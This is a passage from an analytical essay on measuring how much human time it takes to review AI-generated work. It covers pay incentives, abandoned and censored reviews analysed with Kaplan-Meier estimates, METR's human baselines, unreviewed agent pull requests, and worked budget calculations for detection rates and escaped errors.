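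Reviewers can also be paid for accuracy. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) asked 307 people to judge whether building entrances in 100 photographs were accessible by wheelchair. They promised a random half of them a £3 bonus if at least 8 of 10 randomly chosen answers were correct. People offered the bonus took 27% longer per photograph (3.14 seconds instead of 2.47) and answered 80.1% correctly instead of 78.2%. The researchers also varied the instructions, and detailed rules raised accuracy from 74.9% to 85.6% compared with a vague standard while adding only 0.39 seconds per photograph. Taking longer went with higher accuracy only among people who had detailed rules. The task was again image labelling, but the result suggests that paying for accuracy can make reviewers of AI work take longer without making their reviews much better,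 especially if they don't know exactly what to check.

Faster work isn't always worse. Mao and colleagues cite a study of a car windscreen replacement company where productivity rose by 44% after it switched from hourly pay to a fee per windscreen. That means about 31% less time per windscreen if the hours stayed the same. The company also had a policy that discouraged careless work. Such a policy is easier to enforce for windscreens than for reports, since customers are likely to notice a leak but may never notice a wrong figure.

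### Does a 20-minute review mean a 20-minute check?

Suppose a company pays a fixed fee and finds that its reviewers take 20 minutes per report on average. It can conclude that the check takes 20 minutes only if all of the following are true:

1. The 20 minutes include all the work that the reviewers did on the report.
2. The reviewers did the checking themselves instead of handing it to an AI model.
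3. They found the share of errors that the company requires, without rejecting too much correct work.
4. The people who will do future reviews are as fast as these reviewers.

A time can meet the conditions on the list even if pay affected it. If a fixed fee makes reviewers drop idle minutes and they still find enough errors, 20 minutes is a better estimate than the 30 they might record with hourly pay. But a company that knows only the average time and the fee can't tell whether reviewers found enough errors, and it has little evidence about the other conditions.

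The fee can also determine which reviewers stay. At $15 per review, someone who needs 60 minutes earns $15 an hour and may look for other work, while someone who needs 20 minutes earns $45 an hour and has a good reason to continue. After a few months, most of the remaining reviewers will be fast. They may be experts or may be skimming. If they are experts, 20 minutes will be too short an estimate for a company that later hires ordinary reviewers.

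With practice, people in the wheelchair experiment took less time per photograph and tended to become more accurate. But Laux and colleagues found that they improved mainly at recognizing entrances without barriers, and less at spotting obstacles. A reviewer could likewise become quicker at accepting good reports without finding more errors in bad ones, so the company should check her accuracy on good and bad reports separately.

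A company can test whether quick reviewers are skilled or just skimming by planting errors in the work they review and comparing the results under different pay rules. If reviewers could choose their own pay, most would choose the better-paid version, which would spoil the comparison. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015) avoided this by paying workers five cents to agree to receive notices of future tasks, then randomly assigning those workers to different payments. A company can randomly assign its own reviewers in the same way.

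If each reviewer works under both payment rules, differences in ability between reviewers don't distort the comparison. Each reviewer needs different reports under each rule, because she would remember the errors in a report she had already seen. The company should assign the reports at random and also randomize the order of the rules. Mao and colleagues cite an experiment by Yin, Chen and Sun in which raising pay during a session improved quality and lowering it reduced quality. If every reviewer started with the better-paid rule, a later fall in error detection could be a reaction to the pay cut.

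Suppose reviewers take 60 minutes with hourly pay and find 80% of the planted errors, but take 40 minutes with a fixed fee. If they search the same way and only stop sooner, they should find about 66%, based on the exponential detection curve. If they still find 80%, without more false alarms, they didn't need the other 20 minutes to reach that rate. The company needs about 150 planted errors under each payment rule to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 66%. With one planted error per report, that takes 300 reviews and about 250 hours.

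## Failed and abandoned reviews

If a reviewer gives up on a report after two hours, her company's average review time may not include those two hours. The review tool may save a duration only when someone submits a verdict, or an analyst may delete incomplete records before calculating the average.

### Four ways to lose a review

| What happens | What the company knows about the time |
|---|---|
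| Nobody accepts the review: reviewers see the report in the queue and pass it over | Nothing, because no clock has started |
| The reviewer abandons it: she starts and gives up without a verdict | A full review would have taken longer than the time she spent |
| A limit cuts it off: a cap, a deadline or a timeout ends the review | A full review would have taken longer than the limit |
| The reviewer reaches a wrong verdict: she accepts a faulty report or rejects a sound one | How long the review took, but not how long a correct verdict would have taken |

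Abandoned reviews and reviews cut off by a time limit are both censored, which means the recorded time is only a minimum for how long the full review would have taken. A two-hour limit stops every review that reaches two hours, whatever the reviewer thinks of the work, but a reviewer may give up because the work is hard. A completed review with a wrong verdict is not censored, so its time belongs in the average time per review, even though its verdict doesn't count as usable.

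Leaving out unfinished reviews usually removes the hardest cases, even if nobody gives up because of difficulty. A time limit stops only reviews long enough to reach it. Random interruptions are also more likely to stop a long review than a short one, because there is more time for them to happen. If there is a 1% chance in every minute that an urgent task takes the reviewer away for good, a 30-minute review has a 74% chance of being finished and a 90-minute review has a 40% chance. But a reviewer may also drop an easy report because it bores her, or ignore one in the queue because it duplicates another.

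Programmers usually propose a change to a software project as a *pull request*, which the project's maintainers review before merging it. *On Wasted Contributions* (2021) reports that pull requests abandoned by their contributors tended to be more complex than others and to have longer reviews. Dropping them from a data set would therefore remove many of the longest reviews. The contributors, rather than the reviewers, gave up on these pull requests, often because they had trouble with the maintainers' comments or never received a review. If a maintainer had already commented, the time she spent on the review was wasted too.

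*Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that submitters abandoned 3.8% of rejected AI-agent pull requests that had received human feedback. Large changes to many files, submitted without a plan, were most likely to be abandoned. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) reports abandonment rates of 21.6% for pull requests reviewed only by people and 34.9% for those reviewed only by AI tools. The two papers count different things, so their rates can't be compared directly. A company that wants to measure its own rate first has to decide whether a review that ended with an unanswered request for changes counts as having reached a verdict.

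### Ten reviews, three of them unfinished

Suppose ten reviewers each open one report. Seven finish, after 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 minutes. The other three stop without a verdict, after 60, 100 and 120 minutes. The finished reviews take 420 minutes in total, an average of 60. With the abandoned reviews included, the total is 700 minutes, or 100 minutes of reviewer time for each of the seven verdicts.

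Neither number says how long a review takes if the reviewer sees it through. The usual way to estimate this is the *Kaplan-Meier estimator*, which comes from survival analysis, the statistics of how long it takes until something happens. *Computational Pathology* (2016) describes its use in medicine, where some patients are still alive when a study ends and others withdraw from it. *Too much information* (2022) applies it to programs that solve logic problems, because waiting for every run to finish would have taken too long. For reviews, the formula is:

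share still unfinished after t minutes = product of (1 − d / n) over all finishing times up to t

where n is the number of reviews still running just before a finishing time and d is the number that finish at that time. An unfinished review counts in n for as long as it ran and then drops out.

| Minute | Still running just before | Finish | Share that continues | Estimated share still unfinished |
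|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 40 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 0.70 |
| 60 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 0.60 |
| 70 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.48 |
| 80 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.36 |
| 90 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.24 |

At 60 minutes, one reviewer finishes and another gives up. By convention, the abandoned review still counts as running at that moment, so it is among the seven at 60 minutes but not the five at 70. Up to and including 60 minutes, each finished review lowers the curve by 0.10. The remaining five reviews then share the abandoned review's 0.10 equally, so each later finish lowers the curve by 0.12.

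The curve falls in steps and stays level between finishing times, as *Two Approaches to Survival Analysis of Open Source Python Projects* (2022) explains. The estimated median is 70 minutes, the time at which the curve first drops to half or below. The median of the finished reviews alone is 60 minutes.

The average is the area under the curve. All reviews are running for the first 30 minutes, which gives 30 minutes. The six steps from 30 to 90 minutes add 10 × (0.90 + 0.80 + 0.70 + 0.60 + 0.48 + 0.36) = 38.4 minutes. From 90 to 120 minutes, 24% are still running, which adds 7.2 minutes. The total is 75.6 minutes.

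This average treats every review still running at 120 minutes as though it had stopped then. Nobody worked for longer than that, so the data can't show what happens later. If the remaining 24% needed another hour on average, the full average would be 90 minutes. The 24% is also very uncertain because there are so few reviews, and its standard error is about 15 percentage points.

### Minutes per verdict and typical full duration

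The 100 minutes per verdict and the 75.6-minute average measure different things. If reviewers keep giving up as they do now, a company that needs 70 verdicts should expect to open 100 reports and spend 7,000 minutes. If it planned with the 60-minute average for finished reviews, it would set aside 4,200 minutes and run out after 42 verdicts.

The Kaplan-Meier curve is more useful for deciding how much time to allow. It suggests that 76% of reviews would finish within 90 minutes and 40% within an hour. It also describes the reports and reviewers without the effect of the current limit, whereas the minutes per verdict depend heavily on when people stop. If the company had cut off all ten reviews at 60 minutes, it would have received four verdicts for 540 minutes of work:

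| | Reviews stop as in the example | Limit of 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Average of finished reviews | 60 | 45 |
| Minutes per verdict | 100 | 135 |
| Share finished after 60 minutes (Kaplan-Meier) | 40% | 40% |

Each verdict now takes 35% more reviewer time under the limit, because six reviewers each spend up to an hour without reaching a verdict. A manager who looked only at finished reviews would think that the limit had made reviewing 25% faster.

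The comparison also helps the company decide whether reviewers should carry on. If the three unfinished reviews had needed less than 300 more minutes in total, the company would have had ten verdicts in less than 1,000 minutes, or less than 100 minutes each. If it gives the three reports to new reviewers instead, they may have to start from the beginning, wasting some or all of the 280 minutes already spent. Notes from the first reviewer could save part of that time.

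Wrong verdicts further increase the time spent per usable verdict. If an audit finds that one of the seven reviewers accepted a faulty report, the company has six usable verdicts, at 117 minutes each. The Kaplan-Meier calculation still counts that review as completed, so the curve estimates the time to any verdict, right or wrong. It can look excellent for a team that accepts everything after a brief check.

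Calculating minutes per verdict requires knowing when people gave up as well as how many did, because they may have stopped almost immediately. In *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness* (2021), 681 online workers began a task that involved judging whether statements were true. About 29% completed it, 52% abandoned it and 18% failed the quality checks too many times. 27% left right after an introductory questionnaire, before they had judged anything. In a similar task in *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), 302 of 2,742 workers (11%) finished. Abandonment was higher than in an earlier task with fewer questions, and 98% of those who abandoned the task did so at the first statement. Checking whether statements are true is closer to reviewing AI work than labelling images is, but the statements in these studies did not come from an AI.

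If a company pays only for finished reviews, the time spent by people who give up is missing from both its invoices and its average review time. Its bill is then lower than the total time worked would cost at a normal wage, because the people who gave up worked unpaid. The company's costs may still rise later if experienced reviewers refuse difficult reports or ask for a higher fee.

### When people give up because the case is hard

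The Kaplan-Meier estimator treats a review that stopped at 60 minutes as if it would have continued like the other reviews still running at that point. This assumption is reasonable if a fire alarm ended the review, but not if the reviewer stopped after realising that the remaining checks would take all day.

Suppose 60 of 100 reports take 40 minutes to review and 40 take 200 minutes, so the true average is 104 minutes. After 20 minutes, reviewers can tell which kind they have, and they abandon all the long ones. The remaining reviews all finish at 40 minutes. The estimator therefore gives an average of 40 minutes, which is the same as averaging only the finished reviews and 64 minutes too low. If fire alarms had instead stopped a random 40 reviews after 20 minutes, the remaining 60 would contain about the same mix of short and long reviews as the original 100, and the estimate would be about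 104 minutes. The records of the unfinished reviews are identical in both cases, showing 40 reviews that stopped after 20 minutes.

*Exploring Microtask Crowdsourcing as a Means of Fault Localization* (Adriano and van der Hoek, 2016) gives direct evidence that people abandon hard checks. Adriano and van der Hoek paid workers on Mechanical Turk to look for known faults in eight pieces of Java code, each between 7 and 78 lines long. Each worker had to answer three questions about one piece, such as whether a certain loop might have caused a failure. An answer took 367 seconds on average. People had written the code, but the work was very close to reviewing an AI's code change.

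Of the 648 workers who passed a programming test, 151 (23%) did not complete any set of questions. Among the 106 people who gave a reason for quitting, 69 said the task was too difficult, 11 said it was too long, 7 said it was boring and 19 had other reasons. The longer the piece of code, the larger the share who quit because of difficulty (a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match in order). The strength of this relation is uncertain because there were only eight pieces of code. Still, a typical review time calculated from the completed answers would be based on too few answers about long code.

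Professional developers were less likely to quit, and hobbyists and undergraduates made up 63% of those who quit. The completed answers therefore came disproportionately from stronger programmers working on easier code. The experiment also lost work to a two-hour timeout, and Adriano and van der Hoek asked the workers who ran into it to do a different task instead.

A company can reduce this problem by calculating a separate curve for each kind of output, such as short, medium and long code changes. It then only has to assume that a review that stopped at 60 minutes would have continued like other reviews of the same kind of output. This helps if reviewers give up because code is long, but not if they give up because code is unusually confusing for its length, unless the company can measure how confusing it is in advance.

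It can also calculate how wrong the estimate could be. In the example with ten reviews, the average up to 120 minutes would be lowest, at 70 minutes, if each of the three unfinished reviews was about to end when it stopped, and highest, at 78, if all three would have lasted at least 120 minutes. The range around the estimate of 75.6 is narrow because two of the three reviewers stopped only after 100 minutes or more. In the example with 100 reports, where 40 reviewers stopped after 20 minutes, the average up to 200 minutes could be anywhere from 32 to 104, so the records give very little information about it.

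When the range is that wide, the company needs new data. It can draw a random sample of the abandoned reports and pay someone to finish reviewing them with no time limit. In this example, reviewing ten of the 40 long reports would be enough to discover that they take 200 minutes. In practice, the second reviewer may be more patient or more skilled than the person who gave up, so her time may differ from what the first reviewer would have needed.

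### METR's human baselines

The best-documented case of excluding failed attempts comes from timing people as they did tasks, not as they reviewed AI work. To calculate time horizons, METR needed to know how long its tasks take people. It hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and recorded their attempts, which it calls *baselines*. Many of the tasks came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours. METR set each HCAST task's length to the average time of its successful baselines, excluding the failed ones.

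*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports 286 successes on the longer tasks. It gives the number of attempts as 558 in one place and about 460 in another, so either 49% or about 38% failed. On a separate set of tasks that take only seconds, 236 of 249 attempts succeeded. The baselines took 2,529 hours in total, almost all of it on the longer tasks. If there were 558 attempts at the longer tasks, METR paid for about 4.5 hours per attempt and 8.8 hours per success.

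METR offered baseliners bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than other baseliners. It says the payment scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early so they could move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. METR paid for up to eight hours per task, but by the measure it uses for AI models, the baseliners had a time horizon of only about 1.5 hours. METR thinks the incentives made this figure artificially low.

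METR says it left out the failures partly because including them would have required far more baselines, to estimate how the chance of success grows with time on each task. It also wanted to exclude failures with causes that don't apply to AI models, such as a person's boredom, interruptions or lack of expertise in a particular task. METR acknowledges that keeping only successes makes the tasks look shorter than they are. This underestimate is worst for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeed. If a task that METR rates at two hours really takes four, a model that completes it is more capable than its time horizon suggests.

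The defence works well for people without the right expertise, if the aim is to find out how long a qualified person takes. It works less well for interruptions and boredom, which are unrelated causes of the kind the Kaplan-Meier estimator can handle. Someone who stops after five hours because she is bored has still shown that the task would take her longer than five hours. By contrast, a person who guesses wrong after ten minutes has revealed little about how long a right answer would take. In METR's January 2026 note, one of the paper's main authors grants that survival analysis would lengthen the estimates if it treated a failed baseline as evidence that the task takes longer than the baseline lasted.

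A company that averages only its successful reviews would shorten its estimates in the same way, but with less justification. METR wants to know how hard a task is for an AI, which doesn't depend on whether a human gets bored. The company wants to know what human reviewers will cost, and future reviewers will also get bored or be called away, so its budget should include the time spent on unfinished reviews.

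*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* criticises the method, saying that most attempts were effectively cut off after eight hours. It gives the example of two tasks, one that takes people 1 to 10 hours and another that takes 1 to 100, with every duration in each range equally likely. If only attempts of up to eight hours can succeed, the successful times average 4.5 hours for both tasks, although the true averages are 5.5 and 50.5 hours. The failure rates show the difference, because 78% of people finish the first task within eight hours and only 7% finish the second. A Kaplan-Meier curve would put the median of the first task at 5.5 hours and show that the second takes most people more than eight.

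If nobody succeeded at a task, METR had to estimate its length, which could introduce an error in the opposite direction. The contributor's task never had a successful baseline, and METR's estimate relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited. Both earned more if the tester reported more hours. The contributor says they were honest but is uncomfortable with the incentive, and points out that METR lists the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

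When the contributor repeated the analysis without the tasks whose lengths were estimated, the projected date for AI completing month-long tasks hardly changed. The post suggests that the exact lengths may have made little difference because AI models failed most of those tasks anyway. A METR author replied that the organisation had already spent more than $150,000 on baselines and wished it had them for every task. The January note adds that most of the longer tasks have no baselines, so a consistent error in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent speed-up in progress in 2025.

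METR cares most about how fast time horizons grow, and an error that makes every task look 30% too short leaves the growth rate unchanged. The same error would lead a company to budget too little for review.

### Reviews that nobody starts

No calculation based on recorded durations can correct for reviews that never began. Such reviews seem to be common for pull requests from AI agents. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, studied 33,596 of these pull requests in popular projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They classified a random sample of 600 rejected ones and found that 228 (38%) had closed without any meaningful human interaction, often after long inactivity. Another 38 were no longer accessible, so the share among those they could classify was 41%. The share among all rejected pull requests may differ, because the sample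 was balanced across five AI agents, while OpenAI's Codex had written 65% of all the pull requests studied.

Size may be one reason maintainers don't start a review. One maintainer complained that a pull request was "a LOT to review" and asked for smaller ones. Ehsani and colleagues found that unmerged pull requests tended to change more lines and files than merged ones. This is only indirect evidence that reviewers avoid large changes, because they didn't compare reviewed with unreviewed pull requests. Many unreviewed pull requests could also have been easy to judge. In 142 of the 600 cases, maintainers rejected a pull request because another already made the same change, which a reviewer who knows the project can often see in a moment.

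A pull request with no recorded review may still have been inspected. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests and found no recorded review for 61.4% and human participation in review for only 15.9%. The paper warns that maintainers may inspect code without leaving a comment. Ehsani and colleagues, who studied the same number of pull requests, report that 24,014 were merged. If the two data sets are the same, at least 11,039 pull requests, about a third, were merged with no recorded review. Some of those merges probably followed a quick, silent look. A data set built from comments would miss these short reviews, making the average review time too long. Leaving out large pull requests that nobody dared to start reviewing makes the average too short.

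In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), 50.2% of pull requests from agents had no review comments, compared with 37.9% of those from people. Most often, the only person who examined an agent's code was the one who had asked for it. Any time they spent checking it before submitting the pull request would not appear in the project's review records.

METR's second productivity experiment shows how the selection of participants and tasks before work begins can distort a comparison of times. As in the first experiment, participants wrote software rather than reviewing it. From August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first trial. Developers again chose their own tasks, and AI was allowed or forbidden at random, but METR now paid $50 an hour instead of $150, and developers had become more reluctant to work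 without AI. Some didn't want to take part. Of those who did, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Others submitted tasks but were less likely to finish them if AI was forbidden, and one developer finished none of the tasks where it was.

One participant admitted to avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. If a developer has two such tasks and eight ordinary ones that take 4.5 hours with AI and 5 hours without, AI reduces the total working time by 50%, from 80 hours to 40. If she withholds the two large tasks, the measured reduction is only 10%, from 40 hours to 36. If she submits all ten but abandons the large ones whenever she has to do them without AI, the completed tasks average 4 hours with AI and 5 without, so the measured reduction is 20%. Random assignment can't prevent either error, because she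 withholds tasks before they are assigned and abandons them afterward.

METR estimated that AI reduced working time by 18% for the returning developers (with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). It thinks the true savings were probably larger but considers the data very weak evidence of how much larger. The lower pay probably contributed to the problem. A company that cuts its review fee could lose difficult reviews in the same way and see its average review time fall as a result.

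For future experiments, METR is considering higher pay, shorter and more intensive studies, and fixed tasks that participants don't choose. Fixed tasks are easier to arrange for reviews because the outputs already exist. The company can assign reports at random instead of letting reviewers pick from a queue, and record every refusal along with the report's length and type.

If reviewers must be free to refuse reports, the company can follow up on a sample of the ones they refuse. Suppose they accept 700 of 1,000 reports and take 60 minutes on average. The company draws 20 of the other 300 at random and pays enough to get all 20 reviewed. These reviews take 150 minutes each on average. The estimated average for all 1,000 reports is then 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 150 = 87 minutes. If review times for the refused reports have a standard deviation of 90 minutes, the 95% interval runs from about 75 to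 99 minutes. Without the sample, the company would have used 60 minutes, which is well below this interval.

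## How the errors change estimates of oversight cost

Multiplying outputs by minutes by price gives the right total only if the minutes include everything people do because of an output. For a budget, it helps to split them into three terms:

cost per output = checking time + chance of rejection × repair time + chance of an escaped error × its later cost

The checking time is the active time reviewers spend on all attempts, finished or not, divided by the number of outputs that receive a verdict. The later cost is the time someone spends dealing with an error after a reviewer has accepted the output. Strictly speaking, it isn't part of the oversight cost, but without it, a review that finds no errors would always have the lowest cost.

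The two chances depend on the share of outputs that contain an error (e), the detection rate (d) and the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly reject (f):

chance of rejection = e × d + (1 − e) × f

chance of an escaped error = e × (1 − d)

This model adds false alarms to Lijo's model of checking. Both assume that an output contains at most one error that matters and that repairs always succeed.

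The analyst from the earlier example spent 170 minutes on her review and 50 on repairs. Suppose 30% of such reports contain an error, she detects 80% of the errors, she wrongly rejects 5% of the correct reports, and each error she misses takes someone ten hours to sort out. She then rejects 27.5% of the reports, which adds an average of 14 minutes of repair per report. She misses errors in 6% of the reports, which adds another 36 minutes, for an average total of 220 minutes per report. If she sent the rejected reports back to the agent instead of repairing them, she would save most of the 14 minutes, but reviewing them a second time would add 47 minutes to the average.

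When different people check the work, repair it and deal with the consequences, the company has to price the time spent on each task at the wage of the person doing it. Lijo also recommends stating the AI's running cost separately in money, because converting it into minutes requires choosing a wage.

### Which way each error pushes the estimate

The table shows whether each error makes the estimate higher or lower than the true cost of reviews that meet the required detection rate.

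| Error | Term | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Using completion time | Checking | **Depends:** usually too high, but too low if the reviewer has to read a long record of an agent's run |
| Using grading time | Checking | **Depends:** graders need not find errors, but they may read several outputs and write reasons |
| Using elapsed time | Checking | **Depends:** it includes pauses and omits work outside the tool |
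| Using a log with a short idle cut-off | Checking | Too low |
| Using remembered time | Checking | **Depends** on the question and on the length of the review |
| Timing reviewers who earn a fixed fee | Checking | **Depends:** too low if they skim, about right if they only drop idle minutes |
| Timing reviewers who earn an hourly wage | Checking | Too high if they add idle minutes |
| Using records that stop at a paid-time cap | Checking | Too low |
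| Averaging only finished reviews | Checking | Usually too low |
| Missing the reviews that nobody started or recorded | Checking | **Depends:** too low if people avoid long reviews, too high if quick looks leave no record |
| Using a median or geometric mean | Checking and repair | Too low if a few cases run long |
| Assuming a full redo after every rejection | Repair | Too high |
| Ignoring false alarms | Repair | Too low |
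| Assuming that reviewers find every error | Escaped errors | Too low |
| Measuring detection with easy planted errors | Escaped errors | Too low |

Several of these errors can affect the same figure. The times in a log of finished reviews by people paid a fixed fee may be too low for three reasons at once. Elapsed time for finished reviews may be roughly right because the pauses it includes offset the unfinished attempts it leaves out, but it would become too low if reviewers took fewer breaks.

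### Which average a budget needs

Suppose five reviews take 20, 30, 40, 60 and 250 minutes. A company pays for 400 minutes, which is five times the arithmetic mean of 80. Multiplying the median of 40 by five would give only 200 minutes. The geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the five times multiplied together, is about 51 and would give 257 minutes. Deleting the 250-minute review as an outlier lowers the arithmetic mean to 37.5 and would give 187.5 minutes, the least accurate of these estimates.

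METR uses geometric means to combine several people's times for the same task. In its January 2026 note, METR says that arithmetic means would raise the averages by about 25%. These are times for doing tasks rather than reviewing AI work, but the arithmetic mean is also higher than the geometric mean for any set of times with a few very long ones.

Its size depends on how widely the times are spread. If the logarithms of the times form a bell curve with standard deviation s, then:

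arithmetic mean = median × exp(s² / 2)

In a March 2026 post, METR estimates s at 0.78 for different people's times on one task, so about 80% of single timings are within a factor of three of the task's true length. With that value, the mean is 36% above the median, and the arithmetic mean of three or four timings per task is roughly 25% higher than their geometric mean. Review times for different reports probably vary more, because the reports differ as well as the people.

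The choice of average also affects comparisons. A new review tool might make a one-hour review take 1.5 hours and a ten-hour review take 8. The geometric mean of the two ratios, 1.5 and 0.8, is about 1.10, so the tool seems to make reviewers 10% slower. But total review time falls from 11 hours to 9.5, a saving of 14%.

Lijo found a smaller disagreement of this kind in the data from METR's trial of software developers using early-2025 AI tools. METR's 19% slowdown comes from a regression on the logarithm of time, which compares geometric means. Lijo compared arithmetic means, with the same adjustment for the developers' forecasts, and got 24%. The times with AI were more spread out, so their arithmetic mean was further above their geometric mean. Without the adjustment the increase is 34%, but some of that is chance, because the issues where AI was allowed had forecasts 9% longer on average.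 A manager who wants to know how many extra hours to pay for needs the 24% figure, although its 95% interval runs from 0.4% to 53%.

A few long reviews can dominate the arithmetic mean. With the spread that METR found, the 95% interval is about ±25% for an average of 50 reviews and about ±40% for an average of 20.

### A budget for 1,000 long reports

In a hypothetical example, a company expects an agent to write 1,000 long reports next year and wants a verdict on each. Its review tool recorded an average of 60 minutes per finished review.

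| Estimate | Minutes per report | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| Finished reviews only | 60 | 1,000 |
| All attempts, at 100 minutes per verdict | 100 | 1,667 |
| With another 20% for work outside the tool | 120 | 2,000 |
| With detection raised from 60% to 90% | 302 | 5,030 |
| Completion time used instead | 420 | 7,000 |

The figure of 100 minutes per verdict comes from the earlier example with ten reviews, three of them unfinished. In tests with planted errors, the reviewers found 60% of the errors, but the company needs them to find 90%. On the exponential detection curve, search time is proportional to −ln(1 − detection rate), so the reviewers need ln(0.1) / ln(0.4) ≈ 2.51 times as long to reach 90%.

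The careful estimate is five times the first one. At $60 an hour, the company would set aside $60,000 for work that costs about $302,000. An estimate based on the seven hours a person needs to write such a report would be $420,000, which is 39% above the careful estimate but 3.5 times the cost of reviews with 60% detection. Review time varies with the detection rate and completion time does not, so whether completion time is a tolerable substitute for review time depends on the detection rate.

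Multiplying the corrections assumes that they are independent. For example, it assumes that a longer search doesn't make reviewers give up more often. The factor of 2.51 also assumes that reviewers spend all their checking time searching, that they search equally well throughout, and that every error can be found. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption in the budget | What may happen instead | Total hours |
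|---|---|---|
| All the time is search | A third goes to set-up and writing reasons, and doesn't grow | 4,020 |
| Detection follows the exponential curve | Reviewers work through a list, so 90% takes 1.5 times as long as 60% | 3,000 |
| Reviewers search equally well throughout | Once they have found 60%, errors take twice as long to find | 8,050 |
| Reviewers give up on three in ten reviews | They give up on half of the longer reviews, after proportionally more time | 7,710 |
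| All attempts involve work outside the tool | Only the finished ones do | 4,690 |

If a fifth of the errors can never be found by reading the report, as in an earlier example, the company cannot detect 90% of them, no matter how many hours it adds.

The assumption that all checking time is search is almost certainly wrong. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 people ranked eight code-review activities by how much time they spent on them. Running the code or trying it out ranked about one place higher for AI-written changes than for human-written ones, while reasoning about complicated logic remained central for both. Running the same tests for longer doesn't find more errors, so that part of a review shouldn't be multiplied by 2.51. But self-reported ranks aren't enough to calculate how many minutes to leave out.

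So far the budget covers only checking. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 reports contain an error, a repair takes 50 minutes, an escaped error costs ten hours later, and reviewers raise no false alarms:

| Hours | 60% detection | 90% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | 2,000 | 5,030 |
| Repair | 150 | 225 |
| Escaped errors | 1,200 | 300 |
| Total | 3,350 | 5,555 |

The more careful review takes 3,105 more hours of checking and repair and stops 90 more errors. It is therefore worthwhile only if each error that gets through would take up more than 34.5 hours. Lijo calls this kind of threshold the *break-even defect cost*. Lijo puts it at about 48 minutes for the consultants in the GPT-4 experiment, so GPT-4 was worth using there only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer in less time than that.

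A company could also take the time from one kind of review and the detection rate from the other. With 2,000 hours of checking and 90% detection, the total would be 2,525 hours, which is lower than the total for either review. This can easily happen when the minutes come from one study and the accuracy comes from another.

According to Lijo's calculation, the company would have to audit about 300 reports in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are wrong. It would need to do this before budgeting nothing for review, even if the agent seems reliable. At 302 minutes each, the audits would take about 1,500 hours, and the auditors would still miss some errors.

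A company that doesn't know the error rate is safer guessing too high. In Lijo's model, if finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, a reviewer who thinks the AI is ten times more reliable than it is wastes 33.5 minutes per output, including later losses from missed errors. A reviewer who thinks it is ten times less reliable than it is wastes 7 minutes. This holds if errors are common enough that both reviewers do some checking.

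### From short outputs to long ones

Short reviews are cheaper to time, so a company may time those and scale up the result. That works only if review time is proportional to length, as *The Novelty Bottleneck* assumes. With the fixed set-up time and the comparisons between sections described earlier, the formula is:

review time = set-up + sections × time per section + pairs of sections × time per pair

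With 15 minutes for set-up, 10 per section and 1 for comparing each pair, the times are:

| Sections | Set-up | Reading | Comparing | Total | Scaled up from 5 sections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 50 | 10 | 75 | 75 |
| 10 | 15 | 100 | 45 | 160 | 150 |
| 20 | 15 | 200 | 190 | 405 | 300 |
| 40 | 15 | 400 | 780 | 1,195 | 600 |

Scaling up from the time for five sections gives nearly the right estimate for 10 sections, but only half the actual time for 40. Scaling up from a single section, which takes 25 minutes, gives 250 minutes for 10 sections, which is 56% too high. So the direction of the error depends on both the length the company scales up from and the length it wants to predict.

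*DeputyDev* (2025), an evaluation of an AI code-review tool by its developers, identifies switching from other work as the largest fixed component of review time. It also reports that the tool reduced average review time by up to 29% per code change but up to 42% per line. Small changes disproportionately affect the average time per line because their fixed time is spread over few lines. Multiplying that average by the length of a large change therefore counts the fixed time many times over.

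The number of cross-references depends on how the report is structured. Celik and Al-Hashimi distinguish research in which separate lines of inquiry share one question from research in which many claims depend on each other. In the second kind, changing one assumption can force a reviewer to reconsider several claims. The two give no measurements, but a reviewer would probably have much less to compare in a collection of 20 separate company profiles than in a 20-section forecast built on one growth rate.

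Longer outputs also tend to contain more errors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* uses the example of an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time. If the steps are independent, 18% of 20-step runs contain at least one error, and 63% of 100-step runs do. The cost of repairs and of errors that reviewers miss therefore grows with length too, although reviewers may reject more runs early.

Tiredness could slow down long reviews, but short judgments are a poor test of this. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), people looked at pairs of texts and picked the one they thought a human had written. Their choices hardly changed between the early, middle and late parts of a session. But a quarter of those judgments took less than 10.6 seconds, and spotting AI-assisted writing is a different task from spending four hours checking the sources of one report.

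A reviewer can keep the time constant by checking a sample of the claims, but she then learns less from a long report than from a short one. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculate how much less. If a report has 10 claims, two of them false, and she checks five at random, there is a 22% chance that she misses both. If it has 80 claims, the chance is:

(75 × 74) / (80 × 79) = 88%

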